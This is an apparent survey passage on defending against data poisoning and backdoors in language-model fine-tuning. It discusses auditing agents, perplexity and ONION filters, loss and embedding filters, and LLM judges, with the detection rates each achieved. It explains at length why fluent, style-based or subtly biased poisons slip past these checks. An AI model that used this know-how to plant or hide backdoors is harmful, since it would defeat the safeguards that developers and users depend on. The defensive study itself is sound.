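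No pointwise filter can therefore reject such a dataset without also rejecting legitimate data. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of permissible examples, an honest upload of 1,000 examples will contain about 10 flagged ones, and so will an attacker's upload of the same size made of the same kinds of example. Any limit on flagged examples that is low enough to block the attacker will also block the honest customer. The provider could ban the kinds of request that the attacker relies on, but honest customers need those too.

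Moderation has repeatedly accepted encoded or harmless-looking uploads from researchers. Davies and colleagues built pointwise-undetectable attacks that passed both OpenAI's checks and a stricter monitor that caught earlier attacks. The tuned models only answered multiple-choice questions on forbidden subjects, which is much less dangerous than writing out instructions.

Under this argument, the provider can still compare examples with one another or test the model trained on them. Davies and colleagues warn that comparing examples may be difficult because datasets can be very large and contain a lot of unrelated, harmless material.

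### An auditor with access to the data and both models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor to investigate uploads. The auditor could read the dataset one example at a time, request a summary of the whole set, put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models, and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to something it had found in the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger. It chose which tools to use and finished with a risk score from 0 to 10.

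The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five benign jobs, auditing each one 20 times with every set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set. They trained all the models through OpenAI's service, and the attacks evaded its existing defenses. The attacks were two jailbreaks tied to particular standing instructions, one backdoor, two sets of encoded data, one set of insecure code, number sequences from a misaligned teacher model, and ten bad examples among 990 ordinary ones.

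OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the set with ten bad examples, it missed all ten and flagged only ordinary examples, such as a passage that begins with a musing about death. It flags about a tenth of the ordinary dataset.

An upload can pass moderation without being pointwise undetectable. A careful reader would find some of the attack examples odd, and the eight attacks did not include those by Davies and colleagues. The results therefore measure how well the auditor finds uploads that get past a content filter, which should be easier than finding uploads in which every example looks natural.

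The table shows the share of attack audits the auditor flagged with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of benign audits.

| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
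| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

### Why the original model helps

If the original model and the tuned model both answer a harmful request, the weakness was already in the provider's model. If only the tuned model answers, training on the customer's data probably caused the change.

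However, the auditor has to know what to ask, because several of the attacked models looked fairly safe on ordinary harmful requests and misbehaved only when someone addressed them in the way they had learned from the data. An auditor that could question both models without seeing the data was therefore almost useless, at 1.4%. An auditor that could also see the data could form a suspicion and test it on the models. This gives it an advantage over a judge that knows how an attack works but can only read the data. One such judge flagged at most 5.8% of the Phantom Transfer poisons.

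Reading the data and asking the models a few improvised questions did slightly worse than reading the data alone, perhaps because a persistent questioner can get a worrying answer out of almost any model. Results improved with the benchmarks, which send a model 330 requests and return a rate that the auditor can compare with the original model's.

### Why more tools sometimes made it worse

At a 1% false positive rate, adding the summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding code raised it to 56.2%. The drop did not appear at a 5% false positive rate, where detection with the same three sets of tools was 57.6%, 59.5% and 60.1%.

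This is mostly due to a few benign audits. The threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all the benign jobs, so one or two very high benign scores can raise it above the scores of most attacks. With the summary added, at least one benign audit scored as high as any attack, so detection without false alarms fell to 0%.

The 56.2% is just as delicate. The scores run in whole numbers, and a threshold of 9 gave the 1% false positive rate, so it is possible to work out what happened:

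| Score | Attack audits (of 160) | Benign audits (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 80 | 1 |
| 8 or lower | 70 | 99 |

A threshold of 9 catches 90 attack audits, while a threshold of 10 catches only 10. If one more benign job had scored 9, the threshold of 9 would have had a 2% false positive rate and the headline figure would have been much lower.

One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%. Even that range is too narrow, because the audits covered only five jobs, 20 times each, and a real service has far more varied customers. Egler and colleagues also set the threshold using the same audits they used to report detection.

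The results in the 5% column vary less. Every set of tools that included the dataset and a benchmark detected between 57.6% and 60.1% of attacks, compared with 43.1% for the dataset alone. Testing the models therefore seems to add about 15 percentage points, and the auditor's other tools make much less difference.

### Honest jobs that look dangerous

The five benign jobs used two general instruction datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code labeled as educational. The auditor often gave the protein job a high score because it took the answers for false medical information, which was a mistake or at least a judgment outside its expertise.

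Other alarms had some basis. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Someone could use the educational code to obtain working exploits. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm, and an auditor with better tools is more likely to notice this.

Whether these alarms are errors depends on what the provider wants to know. The researchers counted any alarm on a benign job as false, but they had instructed the auditor to rate how risky the model was. A benign job that unintentionally damages a model's safeguards can deserve a high risk score and still count as a false alarm. A provider might reasonably block that model, but it should treat the customer quite differently from an attacker.

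False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare. If a service received 10,000 jobs, 20 of them malicious, the auditor would flag about 11 of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones at the reported rates. Roughly nine out of ten flagged jobs would therefore come from honest customers.

Auditing a job more than once could improve detection. In one version, ten auditors investigated a job separately, and another read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When auditors could only inspect the dataset and question the models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. A single auditor can fixate on a few examples, and an auditor who reads ten reports can probably overrule one erratic judgment more easily.

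A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would probably cost somewhat more than $10. A provider could run them on every job or only on jobs that a first audit had flagged.

### Which attacks got through

With all tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor detected every attack at least once. The number sequences from a misaligned teacher were the hardest to catch. When the auditor flagged them, it was often because a formatting instruction in the prompts looked like a possible jailbreak. The backdoored dataset received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect this is because the auditor's training data included text about "sleeper agents", in which case it may do less well on an attack that nobody has written about.

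A small number of bad examples is easy to miss if the auditor samples the data. If it reads 20 random examples from a dataset in which 1% are bad, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The summary tool solves this by having a cheaper model read the whole set, 100 examples at a time, and copy out anything suspicious. It revealed the attack with ten bad examples in 1,000. It works less well when the examples aren't suspicious on their own, because the cheaper model has to recognize each one as worth copying.

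Results also depend on which model does the auditing. Given only the dataset and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B was worse at drawing out the planted behavior. Much stronger models now exist, so these rates may well understate what a current auditor could detect.

Egler and colleagues expect that their auditor might miss clean-label backdoors and triggers based on meaning, but they tested neither. If the gardening company uploaded its data to such a service, an auditor that read 20 of the 10,000 examples would have about a 10% chance of seeing one of the contractor's. Even if it saw one, a recommendation for a watering can would give it no reason to raise the score, because its instructions concern dangerous behavior.

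## Perplexity and other statistical filters

The gardening company could run a statistical filter on all 10,000 examples instead of a sample, because the filter takes little compute per example. The filter computes a number for each text, and the company discards texts whose number falls beyond a cutoff. The best-known such number is perplexity.

### Calculating perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3, and one with a probability of six in a million has a surprise of about 12. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the *n* tokens of a text:

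perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wₜ* | earlier tokens) )

The table gives worked examples using invented texts. It does not account for how an odd token usually makes the next few tokens more surprising too.

| Text | Tokens | Total surprise | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 20 | 60 | 3.00 | 20 |
| The same, with one odd token inserted | 21 | 72 | 3.43 | 31 |
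| Fluent rewrite of the request | 20 | 58 | 2.90 | 18 |
| Long answer | 200 | 600 | 3.00 | 20 |
| The same, with one odd token inserted | 201 | 612 | 3.04 | 21 |

A filter that discards everything above 25 would catch the short request with the odd token but miss the rewrite. Any cutoff low enough to catch the rewrite would also remove the original request. The filter would also miss the odd token in the long answer, because 200 ordinary tokens dilute it. "Fernley" probably has a high surprise because it is a rare name, but it is one word in a long answer about tomatoes.

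### Deleting one word at a time

A filter can reduce this dilution by testing each word separately. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the perplexity falls. If *p*₀ is the perplexity of the full text and *pᵢ* is the perplexity without word *i*, the word's suspicion score is

*fᵢ* = *p*₀ − *pᵢ*

In the request above, deleting the odd token brings the perplexity from 31 back to 20, so its score is about 11. Deleting an ordinary token raises the perplexity slightly, so its score is just below 0. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the model.

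For ONION, Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to score film reviews containing a trigger. Against a poisoned BERT classifier, ONION cut the success of a rare, meaningless trigger word from 100% to about 40%, but it cut the success of an inserted sentence only from 100% to about 76%. *RAP* (2021) explains that a meaningless word raises a text's perplexity sharply, while a natural sentence hardly changes it. Deleting one word from such a sentence also leaves the rest of it in place.

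The method removed the rare trigger word from 690 of 912 reviews, but it also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. In a clean review of a film about soccer, it removed the word "soccer", which scored 86.90. A real trigger word in another review scored 86.88. The method would probably also remove the Latin names of plants from gardening text.

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than one percentage point, because a classifier can usually label a review correctly with one word missing. But using the same rule to discard whole training examples would remove 29% of the clean data.

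### Inputs in use and training data

Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean the inputs that a finished model receives, and most later tests use it that way. Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, contrast it with BKI, an older defense that looks for trigger words during training. Testing a defense at one of these stages is weak evidence of how well filtering works at the other.

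A filter that screens inputs at inference time can look only for the trigger, because the model has not yet responded. Training data also includes the response, which contains the payload, and it holds all the poisoned examples together, so a filter can look for repetition among them. An attack that passes every test on inputs may therefore still be easy to find in the training data.

A filter applied to training data can miss some poisons and still succeed if too few remain to implant the backdoor, but when a filter screens inputs to a deployed model, every triggered input it misses can set the backdoor off.

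### Style triggers under ONION

Wei and colleagues tested ONION on requests written in the six styles used by BadStyle, requests containing a rare word or a fixed sentence, and plain ChatGPT rewrites. They set the threshold from clean texts and flagged any request in which at least one word scored above it. The table gives the percentage of requests flagged, and each range covers the results from the two language models used to compute the scores.

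| Requests | Alpaca instructions | Customer-support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5–2.0% | 2.0–3.0% |
| Rare word inserted | 82.0–83.0% | 78.5–80.0% |
| Fixed sentence inserted | 9.5–10.0% | 8.0–8.5% |
| Plain ChatGPT rewrite | 1.0% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Biblical | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Poetic | 1.0–6.5% | 0.0–1.0% |
| Shakespearean | 2.0–6.5% | 0.5–1.0% |
| Informal | 7.0–11.0% | 1.5–2.5% |
| Legal | 0.0–0.5% | 0.5% |
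| Step-by-step | 0.0% | 0.5–1.0% |

ONION found about four out of five rare words. It flagged requests written in a biblical style less often than clean ones, although a human reader would spot the style at once. This is probably because old-fashioned words fit well together, so deleting any one of them doesn't make the text more fluent.

These rates were measured on inputs at inference time, but they can be used to estimate the effect of filtering the company's training set. If the contractor's 50 requests each contained a rare word, a filter with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate would remove 40 of them and about 199 clean examples, which would be a worthwhile trade. If the requests were instead written in a biblical style, the filter would remove about 199 clean examples and none of the poisons.

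Lowering ONION's threshold can catch more fluent triggers, but it also alters more clean text. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes such triggers for robot-control models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. At the default threshold of 0, ONION detected 4 of 148 triggered instructions (2.7%). At −5, where it deletes many words that the sentence needs, it detected 56.8% but altered 94.6% of the clean instructions.

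*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar failure when the trigger is emotional tone. After ONION cleaned the inputs, the attack still succeeded at least 98.25% of the time on news classification, while one rival attack's success rate fell to between 26% and 50%.

### Poisons with lower perplexity than clean text

Wei and colleagues also measured the perplexity of whole requests. Requests in all six styles had much lower perplexity than requests with an inserted word or sentence, and several styles were lower than clean text. Step-by-step requests averaged 10.75 on the Alpaca data, compared with 19.12 for clean requests. LLaMA-3.1 rewrote the requests and also computed the perplexities. A model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text, so the gap might be smaller if another model computed them.

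You and Lowd used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of 2,000 poisoned film reviews from each attack with that of the originals. The table gives the average change. For each older attack, it also includes the version that uses only one attribute of that attack's texts.

| Older attack | Change with the full attack | Change with one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence inserted | −123.2 | −306.7 |
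| Unusual sentence structure | −196.5 | −194.8 |
| Biblical style | −270.7 | −257.2 |
| Plain paraphrase | −266.9 | −289.9 |
| Tweet style | −244.7 | −142.8 |

Every attack lowered the text's perplexity on average. The originals must have had an average perplexity above 300, because perplexity can't fall below 1. Many are fragments such as "routine, harmless diversion and little else", which a language model usually rewrites as fuller, more conventional sentences.

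Even the inserted sentence lowered perplexity, although it often landed in the middle of another sentence, making that sentence nonsensical. This can happen because the added words only have to be more predictable than the original fragment, even if they don't belong there. For example, a fragment of 10 tokens with an average surprise of 5.5 has a perplexity of 245. Adding six tokens with an average surprise of 4.0 lowers it to 139. You and Lowd conclude that automatic scores like this one are a poor substitute for human judgment, and their table strongly supports that conclusion for perplexity.

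On this dataset, a filter that discarded the most surprising reviews would probably have removed clean reviews more often than poisoned ones. This inference rests on averages, though, and a few extremely odd clean reviews could account for much of the difference.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested perplexity filtering directly on training data, comparing 100 poisoned examples of written-out reasoning about organic chemistry with 100 clean examples on other subjects. A perplexity cutoff that caught 15% of the poisons also removed 18% of the clean examples. At those rates, the company would discard about 1,800 of the contractor's examples to remove 7 or 8 poisons, slightly worse than choosing examples at random. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets covered different subjects, and some subjects are more predictable than others.

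### Why not discard the most fluent text?

If poisons have unusually low perplexity, a developer could discard text below a cutoff instead of above one, but clear, conventional writing also has low perplexity. AutoPoison's refusals were on average only slightly more predictable than the original answers, so a cutoff that removed most of the refusals would also remove many good answers.

Suppose all 50 of the contractor's answers were in the most predictable fifth of the dataset. The company could remove them all by discarding that fifth, but 1,950 of the 2,000 discarded examples would be clean. The dataset would lose many of its plainest explanations and have a larger share of awkward and eccentric text. The company would also have no way to know in advance where the poisoned answers were.

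*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) illustrates the problem using documents planted in a collection that a model searches when it answers questions. In one collection, the average perplexity was 29.0 for clean documents and 12.2 for planted ones, yet the filter's AUC was only 0.548. The AUC is the chance that the filter rates a randomly chosen planted document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Evidently, a typical clean document was about as predictable as a planted one, and a small number of clean documents with very high perplexity raised the clean average.

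In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents were more fluent than the clean ones, and high-perplexity filters missed all of them. A low cutoff would instead penalize the most reliable legitimate passages, according to the paper. These experiments didn't involve training data, but a similar overlap in fluency between planted and legitimate text would be a problem for any filter that relies on fluency alone.

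### Filtering by training loss

A furious review with the label "positive" can be perfectly fluent. The text and the label are each ordinary, and only the combination is wrong. Training loss can reveal this because it measures how surprising a response is after its request:

loss = −(1/*m*) Σ log *p*(*rₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens of the response)

Here *x* is the request and *r* is a response of *m* tokens. The formula is the logarithm of perplexity, except that the token probabilities are conditioned on the request and usually come from the model being trained.

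In 2023, Wan and colleagues tested loss-based filtering on about 5,000 classification examples, including 100 wrongly labeled poisons. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through the data, ranked every example by its loss and discarded the highest 6.3%. This removed 50 of the poisons, which implies that it also removed roughly 265 clean examples. When they retrained the model on the remaining data, attack success was 35.2%, compared with 92.8% for an unfiltered attack, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

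The result depended heavily on when they measured the loss.

| Model used to measure loss | Share of the dataset discarded to remove half the poisons |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

After six passes over the training data, the filter had to discard 50% of the dataset to remove half of the poisons, which is no better than discarding examples at random. By then the model had learned the poisons too, so their loss was no longer high. Before fine-tuning, nearly every example had high loss, so the filter couldn't single out the poisons. It worked better after two passes, when the model had learned much of the ordinary task but the backdoor still worked only 21.4% of the time. Wan and colleagues could see this because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a developer without that knowledge would have to guess when to apply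 the filter.

The filter was tested only on poisons with wrong labels. Correctly labeled poisons might also stand out as hard to classify, but honest reviews can be hard to classify too, and those are often the examples a classifier most needs to learn from.

The contractor's answers would be harder still to find this way. Good advice about tomatoes is a likely response to a question about tomatoes, and one surprising name in 200 tokens raises the average per-token loss only slightly. Training on several of his examples will probably make the name more predictable to the model, which will shrink even that small increase.

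### Counting words across the dataset

Perplexity, ONION and loss evaluate each example separately, so they can't detect that the same brand appears in 50 answers. The company can detect this by comparing word counts with those in a reference dataset.

The reference data has to cover similar subjects. Compared with general conversation, a gardening dataset would also mention mulch and aphids unusually often, so "Fernley" could be far down the list.

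For classifiers, a defense can check whether a word is associated with a particular label. BKI searches the training data for frequent, influential words and removes every example that contains them. In Qi and colleagues' comparison on film reviews, it lowered attack success by an average of 16 percentage points, while ONION lowered it by 44. *WeDef* (2022) describes a more careful method, BFClass, which uses a language model to find suspicious words in the training set and keeps those associated with a label. It then deletes each word from the examples that contain it and checks whether the poisoned model changes its prediction. This check helps to rule out words that are common for reasons unrelated to an attack.

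All of these methods depend on counting a characteristic word, which a clipped or formal style may not have. You and Lowd report that BKI and ONION both failed to weaken their attacks on classifiers. A developer could measure sentence length or formality instead, but would first have to think of the right feature.

### Grouping examples by meaning

Embedding filters avoid the need to choose a feature, because they work on the list of numbers, *h*, that represents each example's meaning. Spectral signatures finds the direction *v* along which the examples vary most and gives each example the score

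*sᵢ* = ((*hᵢ* − *h̄*) · *v*)²

where *h̄* is the average of all the examples. If the poisons all differ from the clean data in the same way, and the difference is large enough, *v* will point toward them and they will have the highest scores.

With few poisons, the difference has to be enormous. Suppose a share *r* of the examples is poisoned and the poisons are shifted by a distance *d*. They add about *r*(1 − *r*)*d*² to the variance in that direction. To exceed the largest natural variance, σ², the shift must be greater than

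*d* = σ / √(*r*(1 − *r*))

This is about 3.3 times the natural spread at a 10% poison rate, and about 14 times at the contractor's 0.5%. The main direction in his data would almost certainly reflect something harmless, such as the difference between questions about lawns and houseplants.

Clustering methods look for separate groups instead, so they can work even when the poisons don't dominate the variation. But the tomato answers would form a group because they are all about tomatoes, and the contractor's answers would be mixed in with the honest ones. A developer who discarded every small, distinct group would lose data on rare subjects and in minority languages. Clustering weakened several style attacks on classifiers, but not reliably. Neither word counts nor embedding filters stopped Phantom Transfer.

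*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on contributed instruction data, running each on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the complete pairs. Two of the detectors learn what normal text looks like, and the third works from embeddings. Most combinations found no poisons. The best, which used only the responses, missed most of the poisons and had an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1.) The poisons were ordinary request-response pairs on the dataset's own subject, so an anomaly detector had little to find.

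## Language models as auditors of training data

Anomaly detectors look for text that differs from the rest of the data, and good tomato advice that mentions a watering can barely differs. A language model can read the request and response together and judge whether the response suits the request. For example, it might flag a response that recommends a new watering can to someone who asked about yellow leaves. What it catches depends largely on what the developer tells it to look for and how many examples it sees at once.

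| Design | What the auditor sees | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scoring | One example at a time | A standard for good answers |
| Suspicion check | One example at a time | A description of poisoning in general, or of one attack |
| Survey, then filter | A large sample together, then each example alone | The purpose of the dataset |

Quality scoring would probably pass most of the contractor's answers, because the advice is sound. A check for suspicious content might flag the brand name, but it might also flag honest answers that name a product.

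A survey is the method most likely to reveal that the same brand keeps coming up. If the auditor reads 1,000 of the company's 10,000 examples, it will see about five of the contractor's 50, and the chance of seeing at least two is about 97%. It still has to spot those few among about 995 others. Once it identifies the theme, filtering is easy, and in this case a text search for "Fernley" would be enough.

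### Quality scoring

Yan and colleagues tested quality scoring on their topic backdoors in 2023. They expected poisoned examples to score low because each answer followed a hidden instruction that the dataset didn't contain, and so would fit the visible request badly. They used ChatGPT to grade all 52,002 examples and took the grading prompt and cutoff from AlpaGasus, which used such grades to train a better model on less data.

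They ran the filter on seven attacks, each with 520 poisons. The model that wrote the poisons answered test requests with and without the hidden instruction, and the drop in grade in the table is the difference between GPT-4's grades for the two sets of answers. The number of surviving poisons is the size of each filtered dataset multiplied by its poison rate.

| Payload | Drop in grade (out of 10) | Poisons left, of 520 | Poison rate after filtering |
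|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |
| Useless line in Python code | not graded | 6 | 0.07% |

The filter removed between about 80% and 99% of the poisons, depending on the attack. But only about 9,200 examples survived, so it also discarded about 82% of the clean ones. Discarding 82% of the dataset at random would have removed about as many poisons as the filter did in its worst cases.

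The poison rate is a better measure, because removing examples at random would have left it at 1%. It fell to 0.15% or less for four of the attacks. For the positive slant on Biden it rose slightly, because about 20% of the poisoned examples survived, compared with 18% of the clean ones.

The grader evidently responded to how much a payload damaged an answer. Hostile answers about OpenAI were much worse than neutral ones, and almost none passed the grader. Friendly answers about Biden were nearly as good as ordinary ones, and the clean model already gave a positive answer 82.5% of the time. The contractor's answers are more like the friendly ones, so the result is discouraging for the gardening company.

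The grader did well on the Python payload. A check that only runs the code would miss the useless line, because the program still works.

When the researchers retrained on the filtered data, the four attacks with the lowest remaining poison rates had almost no effect compared with a clean model. The other three were weaker but still had some effect. Even the positive Biden attack, whose poison rate had risen, lost some of its effect, perhaps because only 106 poisoned examples remained.

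A grader might also score text written by language models higher. That wouldn't have affected this test much, because text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, wrote both the clean and the poisoned answers. But if the gardening company's staff wrote the honest answers and the contractor used a chatbot, a grader with this bias might discard the staff's blunt replies and keep the contractor's polished ones.

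The same problem makes it hard to interpret the suspicion check in the AutoBackdoor study, where GPT-4 flagged only 5% to 8% of the requests written by an agent. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate to the natural triggers, but GPT-4 could also be less likely to flag model-written requests in general. Ruling that out would require running the check on clean requests written by people and by models.

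### Attacks that a judge can recognize

Phantom Transfer has the most informative tests of suspicion checks and surveys. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and ran it in two versions.

In the basic version, the developer suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. The judge reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples, along with a note that the dataset is meant to teach short answers. It reports whether the set looks poisoned and, if so, how to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. The same model then uses that report to check every example.

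In the "oracle" version, the researchers skipped the survey and gave the judge a full description of the attack, including its target, how the poisons were made, and the explicit and indirect signs to look for.

They first tried the judge on other people's attacks and on clean data. GPT-5, a larger model, did the judging for the encoded answers.

| Dataset | Full description given? | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged |
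|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd inserted word | No | 100% | 6.0% |
| Clean short answers | No | none present | 7.8% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt a Hitler persona | Yes | 100% | 0.07% |
| Answers involving Israeli dishes | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Two sets of encoded answers | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The judge caught every poisoned example in these sets. On the Israeli dishes, a word-frequency filter caught none, even with a clean version of the data as its reference, so reading for meaning helped. Some of the false positives in the first row may also have been worth removing, because according to the paper they lacked the trigger word but were objectionable anyway.

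The perfect score on the encoded answers is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the judge the code and the clean examples looked quite different from the encoded ones. They rebuilt two of the attacks by Davies and colleagues, which hide the answer to a multiple-choice question in the wording of an innocent reply. They then mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 clean ones, which were plain multiple-choice questions answered with a letter.

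A judge could therefore separate the two sets by their format. The test included no honest requests similar to the attacker's, so it neither supports nor weakens the argument about pointwise undetectability.

### The same judge on Phantom Transfer

The judge did far worse on the researchers' own poisoned examples, which were short answers written by a model with a hidden bias in favor of a particular person, country or religion.

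| Target | Flagged without a description | Flagged with a full description |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Reagan | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 5.8% |

Without a description, the judge flagged at most 1.2% of these poisons, but it flagged 7.8% of the clean short answers. It draws up a new list of themes for each dataset, so the two rates come from different filters and don't show that reversing its flags would detect poison. The 7.8% rate suggests that the judge will list a theme even when there is nothing to find. At that rate, filtering a clean dataset of 50,000 examples would remove 3,900 good ones.

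The examples the judge removed from the pro-Catholic data had nothing to do with religion. They included a request for a random password, a request for the first four digits of a credit card number, and a headline about an actor's death. The judge probably picked them because they look slightly risky out of context.

With a full description, the judge at least flagged examples related to Catholicism or Britain. In the pro-Catholic data, it flagged "Latin" as the language of the first printing press and "choir" as a rhyme for "fire" and "spire". In the pro-UK data, it flagged blackcurrants in a list of fruits rich in vitamin C, the British spelling "optimisation", and the equation *y* = *mx* + *c*, which American textbooks usually write with a *b*. A model with no pro-Catholic or pro-UK bias could have written any of these.

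The paper's detection tables don't show how often the fully informed judge flags clean short answers. The reported near-zero false positive rates come from other datasets and other descriptions, so it is unclear whether even the 5.8% is much higher than the judge's rate on clean short answers.

Retraining gives some indirect evidence. Averaged over the four students and four targets, the attack succeeded 55.7% of the time after random removal of a tenth of the data, 53.3% after the basic judge and still 47.7% after the fully informed one. The rate was lower after the informed judge than after random removal in 14 of the 16 combinations, which would be unlikely by chance, so that judge probably removed a few of the more potent examples.

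**These detection rates are low partly because the same model had already screened the poisons.** When the researchers made them, they discarded every one in which GPT-5.1-mini found any sign of the sentiment. The 1.4% to 5.8% is therefore what one more pass by that model could find. It would presumably have caught a larger share of the raw, unscreened answers.

An auditor from another company, or a much stronger one, wouldn't have this disadvantage, but the study didn't test either kind on these poisons. Even a stronger model might not help. In the preference study by Yoon and colleagues, four of five frontier auditors never flagged the harmless-looking data.

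### Evidence that a single example doesn't contain

A judge that was told the method and the target still missed at least 94% of the poisons, and the control datasets help explain why. In each control dataset, a description of the attack can be turned into a test that the poisoned examples meet and the clean ones don't, such as whether a certain word is present or whether the reply matches the code. It is uncertain how much the description helped, because the paper doesn't report how the uninformed judge did on the covert control sets.

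Nobody has found such a test for Phantom Transfer. The instruction "Look for signs of affection for the United Kingdom" is accurate, but most of the answers contain no such signs.

Suppose a model that loves Britain includes blackcurrants in 6% of its lists of fruits, and a neutral model does so in 4%. Bayes' rule gives

odds of poison after reading = odds before × (6% / 4%)

If 0.5% of the dataset is poisoned, an answer that mentions blackcurrants has about a 0.75% chance of being poisoned, so a judge that removed it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Many answers are even less informative. One pro-Catholic example gives "Madrid" as the capital of Spain. A neutral model would give the same answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a very capable auditor that reads only this example can do no better than guess.

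Any evidence of poisoning is in the totals across many examples, and a survey does at least show the auditor many examples. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, so all 1,000 examples in the judge's sample were poisons. But the judge had no neutral sample to compare them with. To detect that blackcurrants came up too often, it would have needed an estimate of how often a neutral model mentions them.

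A developer could instead show the auditor two sets of answers to the same requests, one from the suspect dataset and one from a trusted model, and ask how they differ. None of the judges in the study had such a comparison. The informed word-frequency filter had one and still failed, so a second sample might not be enough. An agent that can also question the trained model could ask it fifty questions about favorite countries, which can reveal a preference that isn't visible in the dataset's answers.

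### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good auditor produces mostly false alarms when poisons are rare. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples and 250 are poisoned, which is the contractor's rate of 0.5%. The auditor catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples. With *r* as the poison rate, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

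*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The auditor correctly flags 225 poisoned examples, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 49,750 clean ones, or about 2,488. Only 8% of its roughly 2,713 flags are therefore correct.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 225 | 2,488 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 250 | 2,488 | 9% |
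| 90% | 1% | 225 | 498 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 225 | 50 | 82% |
| 100% | 6% | 250 | 2,985 | 8% |

Perfect detection barely improves precision, while a lower false positive rate improves it a great deal. The last row uses the basic judge's rates on the backdoor with the odd inserted word. An auditor reported to have "100% detection" can therefore be wrong about roughly 12 of every 13 examples it flags.

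Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flagged examples. Deleting them all removes only 5% of the clean data, which many developers could accept, but the loss may be uneven. A judge that tends to flag requests about passwords and credit cards could remove most of the clean examples on those topics.

Deleting the flagged examples would also leave 25 poisons, which may be enough for the attack to work. In the Virtual Prompt Injection study, 26 poisons among 52,000 examples made 26% of the model's answers about Biden negative.

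If staff check the flags by hand at two minutes each, they need about 90 hours and spend 83 of them on clean examples. A second automatic check could reduce this work. If both checks had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, flagging only the examples they agree on would leave about 203 poisons and 124 clean examples, so 62% of the flags would be right, but 47 or 48 poisons would get through instead of 25. The real gain would be smaller if the second check used the same model with a similar prompt, because it would tend to repeat the first check's mistakes.

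Reading every example is fairly inexpensive for a dataset of this size. Each pass takes 50,000 short queries, and a survey adds one long query. Draganov and colleagues report that their entire study cost several thousand dollars, including all the training runs and the judging and paraphrasing of whole datasets. The Olmo 3 instruction set, with 2.27 million examples, would need about 45 times as many queries, and its long reasoning traces would make each query more expensive. A developer could run a cheap auditor on every example and a stronger one only on the flagged examples, but the stronger auditor would never see the poisoned examples that the cheap one missed.

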